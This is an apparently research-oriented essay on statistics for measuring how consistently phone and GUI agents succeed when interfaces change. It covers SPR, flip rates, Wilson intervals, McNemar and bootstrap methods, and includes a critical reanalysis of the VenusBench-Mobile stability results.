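Adding a condition can lower an agent's SPR but can't raise it, because a task that fails under one of five conditions still counts as a failure when the tester adds a sixth. The drop can be large. In the same business test, the command-typing agent with Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 78.7% but completed all ten instances of only 40.6% of task types. The same agent will therefore usually have a lower SPR in a test with ten conditions than in one with five. If two tests share some base tasks and conditions, their SPRs can be compared fairly by recalculating both using only those.

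SPR also can't exceed the success rate in the worst condition, because a task counts only if the agent completes it in every condition. If an agent completes 30% of tasks on a tablet, its SPR is at most 30%. The tablet layout may confuse the agent, or the agent may be able to do only 30% of these tasks on any screen. A low SPR therefore doesn't show whether an agent lacks consistency or ability.

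The success rates also set a minimum for SPR. If an agent fails 10% of tasks in each of five conditions, its SPR is 50% when all the failures fall on different tasks and 90% when they fall on the same ones. The closer its SPR is to the upper limit, the more the failures overlap. For A and C the limits are 0% and 60%, with one agent at each limit.

The all-or-nothing rule gives a task that succeeds under four of the five conditions the same score as one that succeeds under none. An agent that completed every task under exactly four conditions would have an average success rate of 80% and an SPR of 0%. An agent that completed one task in ten under all five conditions and always failed the rest would have an SPR of 10%. Listing how many tasks succeeded under each number of conditions, from zero to five, takes little extra work and shows how many tasks failed under only one condition.

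When each condition has several runs, multiplying each task's success rates across the conditions and averaging the products over all tasks gives a better estimate of SPR than picking one run per condition. For example, a task with success rates of 100%, 100%, 100%, 80% and 60% contributes 0.48. If the runs are independent, the result estimates the SPR that the agent would get on average from one run per condition. The matching control for five conditions is pass^5 on the original version.

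### Differences between conditions

The success rate in each condition shows that B can't handle dark themes or tablets. The gap between the best and worst conditions summarizes this as a single number, 100 percentage points for B and zero for A and C. This gap reveals a change that harms most tasks, but not one that breaks some tasks and fixes as many others.

Chance widens the gap between the best and worst conditions, because the gap depends on the two most extreme results. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task in every condition, a single run of 20 tasks in each of five conditions will produce an average gap of about 20 points. With ten conditions, the average gap would be larger.

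The flip rate is the share of tasks that succeed under one of two conditions and fail under the other. Between the original and the dark theme, agent C loses three tasks and gains three, so its flip rate is 60% although its success rate doesn't move. *EnvOS* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, gives a useful notation for such comparisons. If N₊ tasks succeed only under the new condition and N₋ only under the reference condition, then for n tasks:

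change in success rate = (N₊ − N₋) / n

flip rate = (N₊ + N₋) / n

Reporting both counts is best, since a reader can calculate either figure from them. *EnvOS* also uses them in a sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. Eight tasks lost and one gained gives a p-value of 0.04, while five lost and none gained gives 0.06. C's split of three and three gives no sign of an effect, because the test detects only changes that go mostly in one direction.

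Some tasks will flip between passing and failing even if nothing changes. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle individual parts of an interface, ran GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 tasks. The model passed 52.5% both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks flipped. In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), between 11.8% and 20.4% of desktop tasks, depending on the model, failed completely in at least one of three identical runs and earned some credit in another. A 15% flip rate after a theme change would therefore be unremarkable for many agents.

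With repeated runs, the tester can subtract this background. Let p be the chance of success on the original and q the chance on the variant. One run of each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the original will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the variant with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two within-condition rates from the between-condition rate leaves (p − q)². If success falls from 90% to 50%, the flip rate between conditions is 0.50, the average within them is 0.34, and the excess is 0.16. If the change has no effect, the excess is zero on average, no matter how erratic the agent is.

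Another option is to count a task as solved only if every run succeeds, and then count the tasks gained and lost, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did for their altered desktops. They also compared the number of successes on each task, which shows changes the stricter count would miss, such as a fall from two successes to one.

### Survival, deviation and average shift

Conditional survival, the share of originally solved tasks that an agent still solves under every condition, separates consistency from ability better than SPR does. It equals SPR divided by the original success rate. An agent with an original success rate of 30% and an SPR of 24% has a conditional survival of 80%, as does one with 90% and 72%. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent measure for interruptions, Robust Success Rate, which is the share of normally completed tasks that a phone agent still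 completes when interrupted by events such as low-battery warnings and app crashes.

The survival rate ignores tasks that the agent fails originally and solves later. It is also based on few tasks when the agent is weak, so an agent that solved three tasks can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Because some original successes are luck, the survival rate needs the same unchanged control as SPR.

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) compare how much an agent's results vary within one version of an app and across versions. They built six simple apps, including a calendar and a messenger, whose appearance and content they can change. For each task, they calculate the standard deviation of the results (1 or 0) over repeated runs in one version, then over the runs in all versions together. The deviation ratio is the first figure divided by the second. A ratio near 1 means that changing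 the version adds little to the variation between runs. A ratio near 0 means that the agent repeats its results within each version but gets different results in different versions, as B and C do.

For three of the models Ullrich and colleagues tested, the deviation across versions was more than twice the deviation within a version, so the ratio was below 0.5. But an erratic agent can have a ratio close to 1 despite a large drop in success. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time in one version and 50% in another. The standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.50, which average 0.40, and the deviation across both versions is 0.46, so the ratio is 0.87. Using only the first version's deviation would give 0.65, and using only the second's would give 1.09, so the tester has to state which version or average the ratio uses. If the agent always succeeds or always fails, both deviations are zero and the ratio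 is undefined.

Ullrich and colleagues also calculate a second ratio using mean absolute deviations, the average distance of the results from their mean. For results of 1 and 0, this deviation equals 2p(1 − p), the probability that two independent runs disagree. The second ratio therefore compares two flip rates.

When a test covers several agents, the mean absolute shift shows how much one factor, such as the font, affects them as a group. The tester averages the size of the change in each agent's success rate from the original, ignoring whether the rate went up or down. In *OpenApps*, a hard-to-read font raised the success rates of four agents and lowered those of two. The average change was less than one point, but the mean absolute shift was 2.8 points.

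Ignoring the sign of each shift prevents gains and losses from cancelling, but random errors no longer cancel either. With twenty tasks, one run per condition and an 80% chance of success throughout, random variation alone would produce a mean absolute shift of about 10 points. Calculating the same figure between two sets of runs under the original condition shows how much of the shift is noise.

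### Outcome, path and cost

Rabanser and colleagues split consistency between identical runs into three parts. Outcome consistency measures whether the agent has the same result, success or failure, each time. Path consistency measures whether it takes similar actions, and resource consistency measures whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

For a task with a measured success rate of p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Using few runs inflates the score. An agent whose results were coin tosses should score 0, but would average 0.2 with five runs per task. Scores based on different numbers of runs therefore aren't comparable. Rabanser and colleagues also corrected a mistake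 in an earlier preprint's calculation, so it helps to check which version of the calculation a published score used.

Path consistency has two measures. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical proportions and 1 when the runs have no action types in common. The second compares the order of the actions, using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. This distance is divided by the length of the longer sequence. Each score is 1 minus the average divergence or normalized distance over all pairs of runs.

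For example, an agent adding an email address to a contact might scroll, tap the field, type the address and tap "save". In another run it might tap the field, type, scroll and tap "save". Both runs contain one scroll, two taps and one typing action, so the first score is 1. Moving the scroll takes one deletion and one insertion, so the distance is 2 out of 4 and the second score is 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents generally chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order.

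To score resource consistency, the tester divides each resource's standard deviation by its mean, averages these ratios, and raises e to the negative of that average. If the standard deviation is 20% of the mean for time and 10% for cost, the score is e^−0.15, or about 0.86.

The overall consistency score weights outcome, path and resources equally. An agent that creates the same correct note every time therefore scores lower if its steps vary. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied paths may be desirable in creative work, and suggest leaving path consistency out of the average for such tasks. For phone agents, the path matters when a company has to audit what the agent did, or when a detour opens or changes something private. It seems better to report path consistency separately than to let it lower the score of an agent whose results never vary.

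Rabanser and colleagues score robustness to paraphrases as the success rate on paraphrases divided by the original success rate, capped at 1. They use similar ratios for changes to the environment and technical faults. Dividing by the original rate puts strong and weak agents on the same scale, so falls from 90% to 81% and from 30% to 27% both score 0.9. But the ratio compares overall success rates, so it doesn't show flips in individual tasks. Agent C would score 1 for paraphrases even though half of the tasks it originally solved fail when reworded. Because of the cap, an agent whose success rate rises from 40% to 60% on paraphrases also scores 1, although at least a fifth of its results have changed.

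### Comparing every pair of runs

Raj and colleagues use the same method to score consistency across repeated runs and across variants. They compare each pair of results with a kernel, a function that scores how similar the two are. For pass/fail results, the kernel is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't. A task's consistency is the average kernel score over all pairs (a U-statistic), and the agent's score is the average over tasks.

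Five wordings of the groceries request give ten pairs of results. If an agent succeeds on four wordings, six pairs match, all of them between successes, so the consistency is 0.6. If it succeeds on three and fails on two, three pairs of successes and one pair of failures match, giving 0.4, the lowest possible score for five results. Raj and colleagues found scores of about 0.75 to 0.90 in tests with reworded prompts. A score of 0.75 means that two results for the same task disagree a quarter of the time.

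They also test whether each score is significantly below 1. Almost every agent will fail this test, because one genuine disagreement is enough to rule out perfect consistency. It is more useful to compare the disagreement across variants with the disagreement between repeated runs with nothing changed.

Their measure for paths makes this comparison. It is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²), and needs at least two runs of both the original and the variant:

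MMD² = average similarity among original runs + average similarity among variant runs − 2 × average similarity between original and variant runs

If pairs of original runs have an average similarity of 0.8, pairs of variant runs also average 0.8, and pairs with one run of each kind average only 0.5, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If all three averages are 0.8, the result is zero, because the agent's path varies no more between conditions than within them. An agent whose path varies greatly from run to run would also score about zero if it varied in the same way on every wording.

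The formula works for results as well as paths. With the pass/fail kernel, it equals 2(p − q)², twice the excess flip rate. For paths, Raj and colleagues use one kernel based on the mix of actions and another based on their order. Converting the Levenshtein distance into a similarity may break a mathematical condition that MMD requires. Their Global Alignment Kernel avoids this by summing the scores of all possible alignments of two sequences instead of using only the best one.

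Scoring the mix of actions separately from their order helped explain one failure. Raj and colleagues moved the description of a coding problem into an issue tracker, so the agent had to look it up. Kimi K2's accuracy in the OpenHands agent program fell to 25.3%, and its consistency of results was 0.605. The agent used much the same mix of actions, which scored 0.931, but in a different order, which scored 0.549. Measures of deviation and looping, such as those in *How GUI Agents Fail*, give more detail about an agent's path.

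### Agents that fail every time

An agent that can't open any app scores as perfectly consistent on most of these measures. The table adds such an agent to the earlier three. Each of the four gets exactly the same results when rerun.

| Measure | A | B | C | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| SPR | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gap between best and worst condition | 0 points | 100 points | 0 points | 0 points |
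| Average flip rate against the original | 0% | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Survival under every condition | 100% | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| Outcome consistency on the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise agreement across conditions | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The useless agent matches or beats A on every consistency measure that doesn't require success, so those measures should always be reported with the success rate. SPR is safer because it can't be high for an agent that fails, but the useless agent and B both have an SPR of 0%, even though B works perfectly on an ordinary phone.

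In practice, agents can also be consistently wrong. On a test of data-processing tasks, Raj and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini in the Codex agent program used a very similar mix of actions on every version (0.96 to 0.98) but had low accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Another part of the explanation may be that a weak model gets a perfect score for outcome consistency on every task it always fails.

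### All-or-nothing or partial credit

Giving partial credit in SPR, so that a task scores 0.8 if it succeeds under four of five conditions, would lose the information that SPR was meant to add. The average of these scores over all tasks is just the overall success rate, which is 60% for A, B and C alike. Reporting how many tasks succeeded under each number of conditions preserves the information. A has six tasks that succeeded under all five conditions and four that succeeded under none, while all ten of B's tasks succeeded under three.

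*MobileBench-OL* (2026), a test of phone agents, reports how often an agent fully completes a task and also gives partial credit within a run, measured as the share of the task's required conditions the agent met. On the longest tasks, Mobile-Agent-V2 succeeded 3.3% of the time but met 19.3% of the conditions. If a dark theme hurt the agent's performance, a success rate this low could barely fall, but the partial-credit score could still drop.

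Graded scores can also rise without any gain in reliability. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, gave phone agents the same tasks in apps filled with content for ten fictional users. Their all-success rate counts a task only if the agent completes it for every user. After extra training on example tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B changed as follows:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
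|---|---|---|
| Subgoals achieved on screens that look the same for every user | 74.6% | 92.3% |
| Tasks completed | 47.5% | 55.1% |
| Tasks completed for all ten users | 22.5% | 20.0% |

The last row is a fall from 27 to 24 tasks out of 120, which may be due to chance. Even so, a developer who looked only at the subgoals would have expected a clear improvement for users. This subgoal score also counts only the screens the agent reached, so an agent that stops early doesn't lose marks for the later steps.

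Strict scoring fits what most users need from a phone task. An agent that finds the right shop, product, size and quantity but enters the wrong address has met four out of five requirements, but the user would probably have preferred that it did nothing. Graded scores are more useful to developers, who need to see whether a weak agent is getting further than before. The main result should require the correct end state, with partial credit reported separately when success rates are too low to compare.

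### What to report

A short report of a consistency test needs three results:

- the success rate in every condition, including the original, with the number of tasks and runs
- the SPR and the number of conditions, beside the share of tasks that succeed in the same number of unchanged runs
- the number of tasks gained and lost under each variant, beside the number that flip between two unchanged runs

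Readers can calculate the gap between conditions, the mean absolute shift and the survival rate from these figures. They need the results of individual runs to calculate the deviation ratio and MMD², or to recalculate SPR for the conditions that two tests share. A published table with one line for each run would make all of these calculations possible, and for a test with 500 runs the file would be small.

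## Reading a real result: the VenusBench-Mobile stability test

In 2026 Gong and colleagues presented VenusBench-Mobile at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In its stability test, the best of nine agents had a Stability Pass Rate (SPR) of 15%, two had 5% and the other six had 0%. Gong and colleagues conclude that "small, realistic changes are often enough to break current agents".

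The published numbers support a narrower conclusion. Only the tablet layout lowered average success. The agents failed most of the tasks even when nothing changed, and 20 tasks are too few to rank the agents by SPR.

### Twenty tasks under five conditions

The test has 20 base tasks. Each agent attempted every task in five versions: the original, one with the instruction translated into Chinese, one with the instruction reworded in English, one in a dark theme, and one on a tablet held sideways. That makes 100 variants per agent.

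Seven of the agents use open models, including MA3, a multi-agent program built around GUI-Owl-7B. The other two agents pair UI-Venus-72B with Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 as the planner. The table gives the published results and adds a last column with each agent's success rate in its worst condition, which is the highest SPR it could have.

| Agent | Original | Chinese | Reworded | Dark theme | Tablet | SPR | Highest possible SPR |
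|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro + UI-Venus-72B | 35% | 35% | 25% | 35% | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 + UI-Venus-72B | 40% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 25% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 15% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 15% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 15% | 20% | 10% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MA3 (GUI-Owl-7B) | 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
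| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 10% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Average | 19% | 19% | 20% | 19% | 11% | 3% | 10% |

Gong and colleagues don't report running any variant more than once. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which is what a single run of 20 tasks would produce.

These results are old for this field, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both came out in 2025. Newer models do much better on the benchmark's 149 main tasks, of which the Gemini pairing completed 36.9% and UI-Venus-7B completed 8.1%. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, published in September 2026 by the team behind the benchmark, gives 48.7% for a new 27-billion-parameter model and 46.5% for one with 9 billion. Its VenusBench-Mobile results cover only the main tasks, so they don't show whether stability has improved too. An agent that completes about half of the tasks could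 have an SPR anywhere between 0% and roughly 50%.

### Most of the changes left average success alone

Nine agents each attempted 20 tasks, giving 180 results per condition. They succeeded 35 times in the original condition, 34 in Chinese, 36 with the reworded instruction, 35 in the dark theme and 20 on the tablet. The next table separates the agents that did better than in the original condition from those that did worse.

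| Change | Tasks gained by agents that improved | Tasks lost by agents that got worse | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese instruction | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Reworded instruction | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Dark theme | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tablet | 0 | 15 | −15 |

These counts are the fewest flips that fit the published totals. UI-Venus-72B completed three tasks on the original and three in the dark theme. These could be the same three tasks or six different ones.

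The SPRs suggest that each agent often succeeded on different tasks in different conditions. MAI-UI-8B completed between three and six tasks in every condition, but no task in all five. It therefore failed each of the three tasks it had completed on the tablet in at least one other condition, even though it did better overall there. The Gemini pairing completed three tasks in all five conditions and had 17 other successes. A task that failed at least once can account for at most four of those, so at least five more of the 20 tasks succeeded in some conditions and failed in others.

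A user would find that frustrating, and it is the best evidence for Gong and colleagues' reading. But the test has no repeated runs of the original as a control, so the flips may have little to do with the wording or the theme. A hypothetical agent might always complete three of the 20 tasks, complete eight others half the time, and never complete the remaining nine, whatever the condition. Its success rate would be 35%, the same as the Gemini pairing's on the original. Its expected SPR would be (3 + 8 × 0.5⁵) / 20, or about 16%, so an agent unaffected by any of the changes could easily score 15%, as the Gemini pairing did.

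The table doesn't support the abstract's claim of "near-zero success under environment variations" even for the strongest agents. The Gemini pairing completed 25% to 35% of the tasks under each change, compared with 35% on the original, and only the SPR is near zero.

The tablet result is more convincing. Seven agents did worse on the tablet than on the original, two did the same and none did better. If the tablet made no difference, seven changes would all go in the same direction with probability 2 × 0.5⁷, or about 1.6%. That figure overstates the evidence because the agents are not independent. They all attempted the same 20 tasks, and some share a model (three agents use UI-Venus-72B and two use GUI-Owl-7B). A verifier that rejected correct tablet screens could also have wrongly marked several agents as failing the same task.

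Some agents lost more tasks under another condition than on the tablet. GPT-5.1 lost five with Chinese instructions and four on the tablet, while the Gemini pairing lost two with reworded instructions and one on the tablet.

### Low ability also keeps the SPR down

The success rates of the Gemini pairing put its SPR of 15% in context. If its successes had fallen independently across the tasks, the expected SPR would be the product of the five rates:

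0.35 × 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3%

If the successes had overlapped as much as possible, the five tasks the agent completed with reworded instructions would also have succeeded under every other condition, and the SPR would be 25%. The observed 15% is much nearer to 25% than to the first figure. The agent could do only a few tasks, but it was fairly consistent about which ones.

UI-Venus-7B completed only one task on the tablet, and it completed that task in the other four conditions too, so its SPR was 5%, the highest possible with that tablet score. GPT-5.1 also had an SPR of 5%, but it succeeded in 28 of 100 runs, compared with 13 for UI-Venus-7B. GUI-Owl-7B completed no tasks on the tablet, so its SPR had to be 0%.

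Across all nine agents, 35 of 180 attempts succeeded in the original version. An agent can't pass more tasks under all five conditions than it passed in its worst one, which limits the combined total to 18. The actual total was 5. The average SPR of 3% therefore reflects both low success rates and inconsistency across conditions. Even if the agents had repeated every original success in the other four conditions, their SPR would have averaged only 19%.

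### Wilson intervals: how uncertain is 3 out of 20?

An SPR of 15% means 3 tasks out of 20, and another 20 tasks of the same kind might have given 1 or 5. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range, using a method that should produce a range containing the true rate in 95% of tests.

The usual textbook method, the Wald interval, takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which are calculated from that same rate. It works badly here. For 3 successes out of 20, the interval runs from −1% to 31%, and for 0 out of 20 it runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 failures don't prove that the agent can never succeed.

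*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the Wilson score interval instead. This contains every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors. For example, if the true SPR were 36%, the standard error with 20 tasks would be √(0.36 × 0.64 / 20), or 10.7 percentage points. The observed 15% is 21 points lower, which is 1.96 standard errors, so 36% is the top of the interval. For an observed rate p, n tasks and z = 1.96, the formulas are

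centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

| Tasks completed in all five conditions | SPR | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | −1% to 31% | 5% to 36% |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |

An agent with a measured SPR of 0% could therefore have a true rate as high as the 15% measured for the best agent. The success rates in single conditions are just as uncertain. GPT-5.1 beat the Gemini pairing on the 20 original tasks by 40% to 35%, with intervals of 22–61% and 18–57%. On the 149 main tasks, the Gemini pairing led by 36.9% to 26.9%.

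The choice of interval matters even more with only a few runs of one variant. The same paper simulated agents based on its DigiWorld results, where about 68% of configurations failed every time and 32% succeeded every time. With three runs per configuration, the 95% Wald interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, because it shrinks to a single point whenever the runs all agree. The Wilson interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time.

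Even the Wilson interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the 20 tasks are independent, and several share an app. In Gong and colleagues' list of apps, 12 of the 80 changed variants use Markor, so an agent that can't find Markor's save button could fail many of them for the same reason.

### McNemar's test: counting the tasks that flip

When two sets of results cover the same tasks, comparing them task by task is usually more sensitive than comparing two separate success rates. Some tasks are too hard for the agent in both conditions, so they can't be used to measure the effect of the change.

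McNemar's test therefore uses only the flips. For single pass/fail results, its exact version is the same coin-toss calculation as the sign test used in *EnvOS*.

The largest drop in the VenusBench-Mobile table, GPT-5.1's fall from eight tasks to three with Chinese instructions, isn't statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, whichever tasks changed outcome. The p-value is lowest if five tasks were lost and none gained, and even then it is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625. Six lost and one gained would also fit the totals, but gives 0.125.

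Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use an approximate version of the test. If b tasks improve and c get worse, they calculate

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and count a result above about 3.84 as significant. Five losses and no gains give 5, or p = 0.025, so the approximation would declare an effect where the exact test doesn't. It is much more accurate when dozens of tasks flip. Their cosmetic changes to the desktop cost Claude Sonnet 4.6 a net 20 tasks out of 361, which is significant by this formula as long as no more than 104 tasks flipped.

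The exact test also has a lowest possible p-value. If n tasks flip and all go the same way, p is 2 × 0.5ⁿ, however large the effect on each task. *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026), a study of agents that test mobile apps, ran into this limit with 12 pairs, which allow a p-value as low as 0.0005, and interpreted the p-values together with records of what the agents did. But reaching 0.05 takes at least six flips, and seven of the nine agents in VenusBench-Mobile completed five or fewer of the original tasks. Even if the dark theme had made these seven agents fail every task, the test would not have shown a significant drop for any one of them.

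Comparisons between agents have the same limit. The Gemini pairing completed three tasks in all five conditions, and six agents completed none in all five. Three task differences, all favoring the Gemini pairing, give p = 0.25, so the best SPR in the table isn't significantly better than the worst.

Testing nine agents on four changes also means making 36 comparisons. At a threshold of 0.05, one or two might look significant by chance. The Holm correction guards against this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) applied it to exact McNemar tests on seven agents, each of which attempted 87 tasks with and without an added checking system, and all seven differences remained significant. In VenusBench-Mobile, an agent that gained no tasks would have to lose at least 11 to pass the first step, but no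 agent completed more than eight of the original tasks.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test: using repeated runs

A tester who runs each variant several times can still use McNemar's test by counting a variant as a success only if every run succeeds. However, a drop from five successes to four then counts the same as a drop from five to none.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the size of each change. Suppose an agent attempts eight tasks five times on a phone and five times on a tablet:

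| Task | Successes on phone | Successes on tablet | Change | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The tester drops the unchanged task and ranks the others by the size of the change, ignoring its sign. Tied changes share the average of their ranks. The ranks of the improvements add up to 1.5, and those of the declines to 26.5. If the tablet had no effect, each rank would be equally likely to belong to an improvement or a decline. Only three of the 2⁷ = 128 ways to assign the signs give the improvements a total of 1.5 or less. Doubling that count to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 6/128, or 0.047.

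If a task counts as a success only when all five runs succeed, four tasks (1, 2, 4 and 6) change from success to failure and none change the other way, so McNemar's test on the same data gives p = 0.125. The Wilcoxon test detects the decline because it also uses tasks 3 and 5 and gives more weight to larger falls.

The two tests gave similarly conflicting results for Kimi K2.5 with clarified instructions. McNemar's test found no significant gain, but the average gain of 0.14 successes per task was significant by the Wilcoxon test. Clearer instructions seem to have made success somewhat more likely on many tasks, but not reliable.

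The Wilcoxon test adds nothing when each variant is run only once, as in VenusBench-Mobile, because every change is then −1, 0 or +1 and all the ranks tie.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

In a larger test, an app has several tasks, each task may appear with several themes or sets of data, and each configuration may have several runs. Runs of the same task tend to end the same way, so 100 runs of one task reveal much less about an agent than one run of each of 100 tasks. An interval that treats all runs as independent will be too narrow.

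The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by reusing the results. The tester draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. The tester then recalculates the score and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores forms the interval. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* does this level by level:

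1. Within each app, draw as many tasks as the app has, with replacement.
2. For each of those tasks, draw from its settings, such as themes, data profiles and starting screens.
3. For each resulting configuration, draw from its runs.
4. Calculate each app's success rate, then average the apps with equal weight.

The paper tested the method on simulated data with 15 apps, eight tasks per app, 27 configurations per task and three runs per configuration. A good 95% interval should contain the true score in about 95% of the simulated experiments.

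| What the bootstrap redraws | Intervals that contain the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and tasks | 95% |

Redrawing only the runs does badly because it treats the tasks in the test as the only ones that matter. In the simulation, the difficulty of tasks within an app has a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. With 120 tasks, this variation alone gives a standard error of 2.3 points (25/√120). Treating the 9,720 runs as independent would give a standard error of about half a point.

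The full method can also produce intervals that are too wide. In another simulation, where all the tasks were equally difficult, its intervals contained the true score every time but were 6.1 points wide. Redrawing only the runs gave intervals 1.3 points wide that contained the true score 86% of the time.

A bootstrap for a stability test should keep the conditions fixed, because the tester chose the dark theme and the tablet deliberately and wants to know about those two. The tester resamples the base tasks, keeping all of each task's results together, and then resamples the runs within each condition. *Who Holds the Pen?* also keeps its paired results together. If the bootstrap resampled the original and tablet results separately, differences in task difficulty would make the effect of the tablet look more uncertain than it is.

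Whether to redraw the apps too depends on what the score is for. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* keeps its 15 apps fixed because they were chosen deliberately, so its intervals describe performance on those apps. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents find faults planted in apps, redraws its 20 apps to show how much the scores depend on which apps are included. Redrawing the apps is better for an agent whose users will have other apps on their phones.

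VenusBench-Mobile has one run per variant, so a bootstrap can resample only the tasks. For the Gemini pairing, the resulting interval is 0% to 30%, close to the Wilson interval. For the six agents with an SPR of 0%, every resampled set also has an SPR of 0%, so the interval has zero width, like the Wald interval. The Wilson interval is safer for those agents.

### How many tasks would be enough?

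Suppose two agents have true SPRs of 15% and 5%. In a test of 20 tasks, the worse agent would match or beat the better one about a fifth of the time. *GUITAR-Bench* reports such a reversal between two real agents. DeepSeek scored higher than GLM in a single run, but GLM had the higher average over four runs.

For a comparison between two separate sets of tasks, the number of tasks each agent needs is roughly

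n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For 15% and 5% the formula gives about 140 tasks per agent, seven times as many as VenusBench-Mobile has. Telling 15% from 10% would take about 680, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

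Giving both agents the same tasks and using a paired test can reduce this number. If the stronger agent completes every task in all conditions that the weaker agent does, about 80 tasks are enough. If their successes are unrelated, the number stays near 140. A tester usually can't know the overlap in advance, so it is sensible to plan for the larger number.

VenusBench-Mobile already has 149 main tasks. Running them all under the five conditions would take 745 runs per agent, and running each original task four more times as an unchanged control would bring the total to 1,341. At five minutes per run, that is about 14 hours on eight emulators. With 149 tasks, an SPR of 15% would have a Wilson interval of roughly 10% to 22%. Some tasks would need new reference images for the tablet, and others may not suit every condition, so preparation would probably take much longer than the runs.

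## What other experiments found when the interface changed

*Benchmarking Mobile Device Control Agents across Diverse Configurations* (2024) introduced B-MoCA, a set of 131 everyday Android tasks in apps such as Chrome, Calendar and Instagram. B-MoCA randomly changes the icon positions, font size, wallpaper, language and device type, so an agent can't rely on one familiar home screen. Later experiments mostly changed one thing at a time, which makes failures easier to trace to a cause.

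These experiments test consistency by showing the agent an equivalent interface, such as a dark theme, recovery by obstructing it with something like an advert or a frozen screen, or both. OpenApps (Ullrich and colleagues), *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) and *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) test both. The DigiWorld test and Park and colleagues' study of ten fictional users used only equivalent interfaces, but they also varied the tasks.

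| Test | Equivalent interfaces | Disruptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenApps | Dark or black-and-white theme, hard-to-read font, German, longer descriptions | Misleading or adversarial text |
| DigiWorld | Theme, stored data, starting screen | None |
| Park and colleagues | Apps filled with different users' content | None |
| AndroidReality | Theme, font size, display size, landscape, date format | Half-loaded screens, adverts, notifications, lost or delayed taps, frozen apps |
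| RealGUINoise (phone part) | Font size, screen orientation | Overlays, promotions, calls, notifications, on-screen keyboard |

### How far success moves between versions of an app

The six OpenApps apps are a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. They run in a web browser, so they are only a stand-in for phone apps. Ullrich and colleagues chose fifteen easy tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, so that the effect of the interface would stand out. A run succeeds only if the apps' stored data exactly match the required end state, so an agent that adds the milk but also deletes something else fails.

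Each task appeared in eight versions: the default, three with a changed appearance and four with changed content. Every change applied to all six apps at once. Seven agents made more than 10,000 runs in total. The table gives the average success rates of five of the models over all fifteen tasks. A sixth model, LLaVA, never exceeded 4%.

| Version | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Kimi-VL | Qwen2.5-VL |
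|---|---|---|---|---|---|
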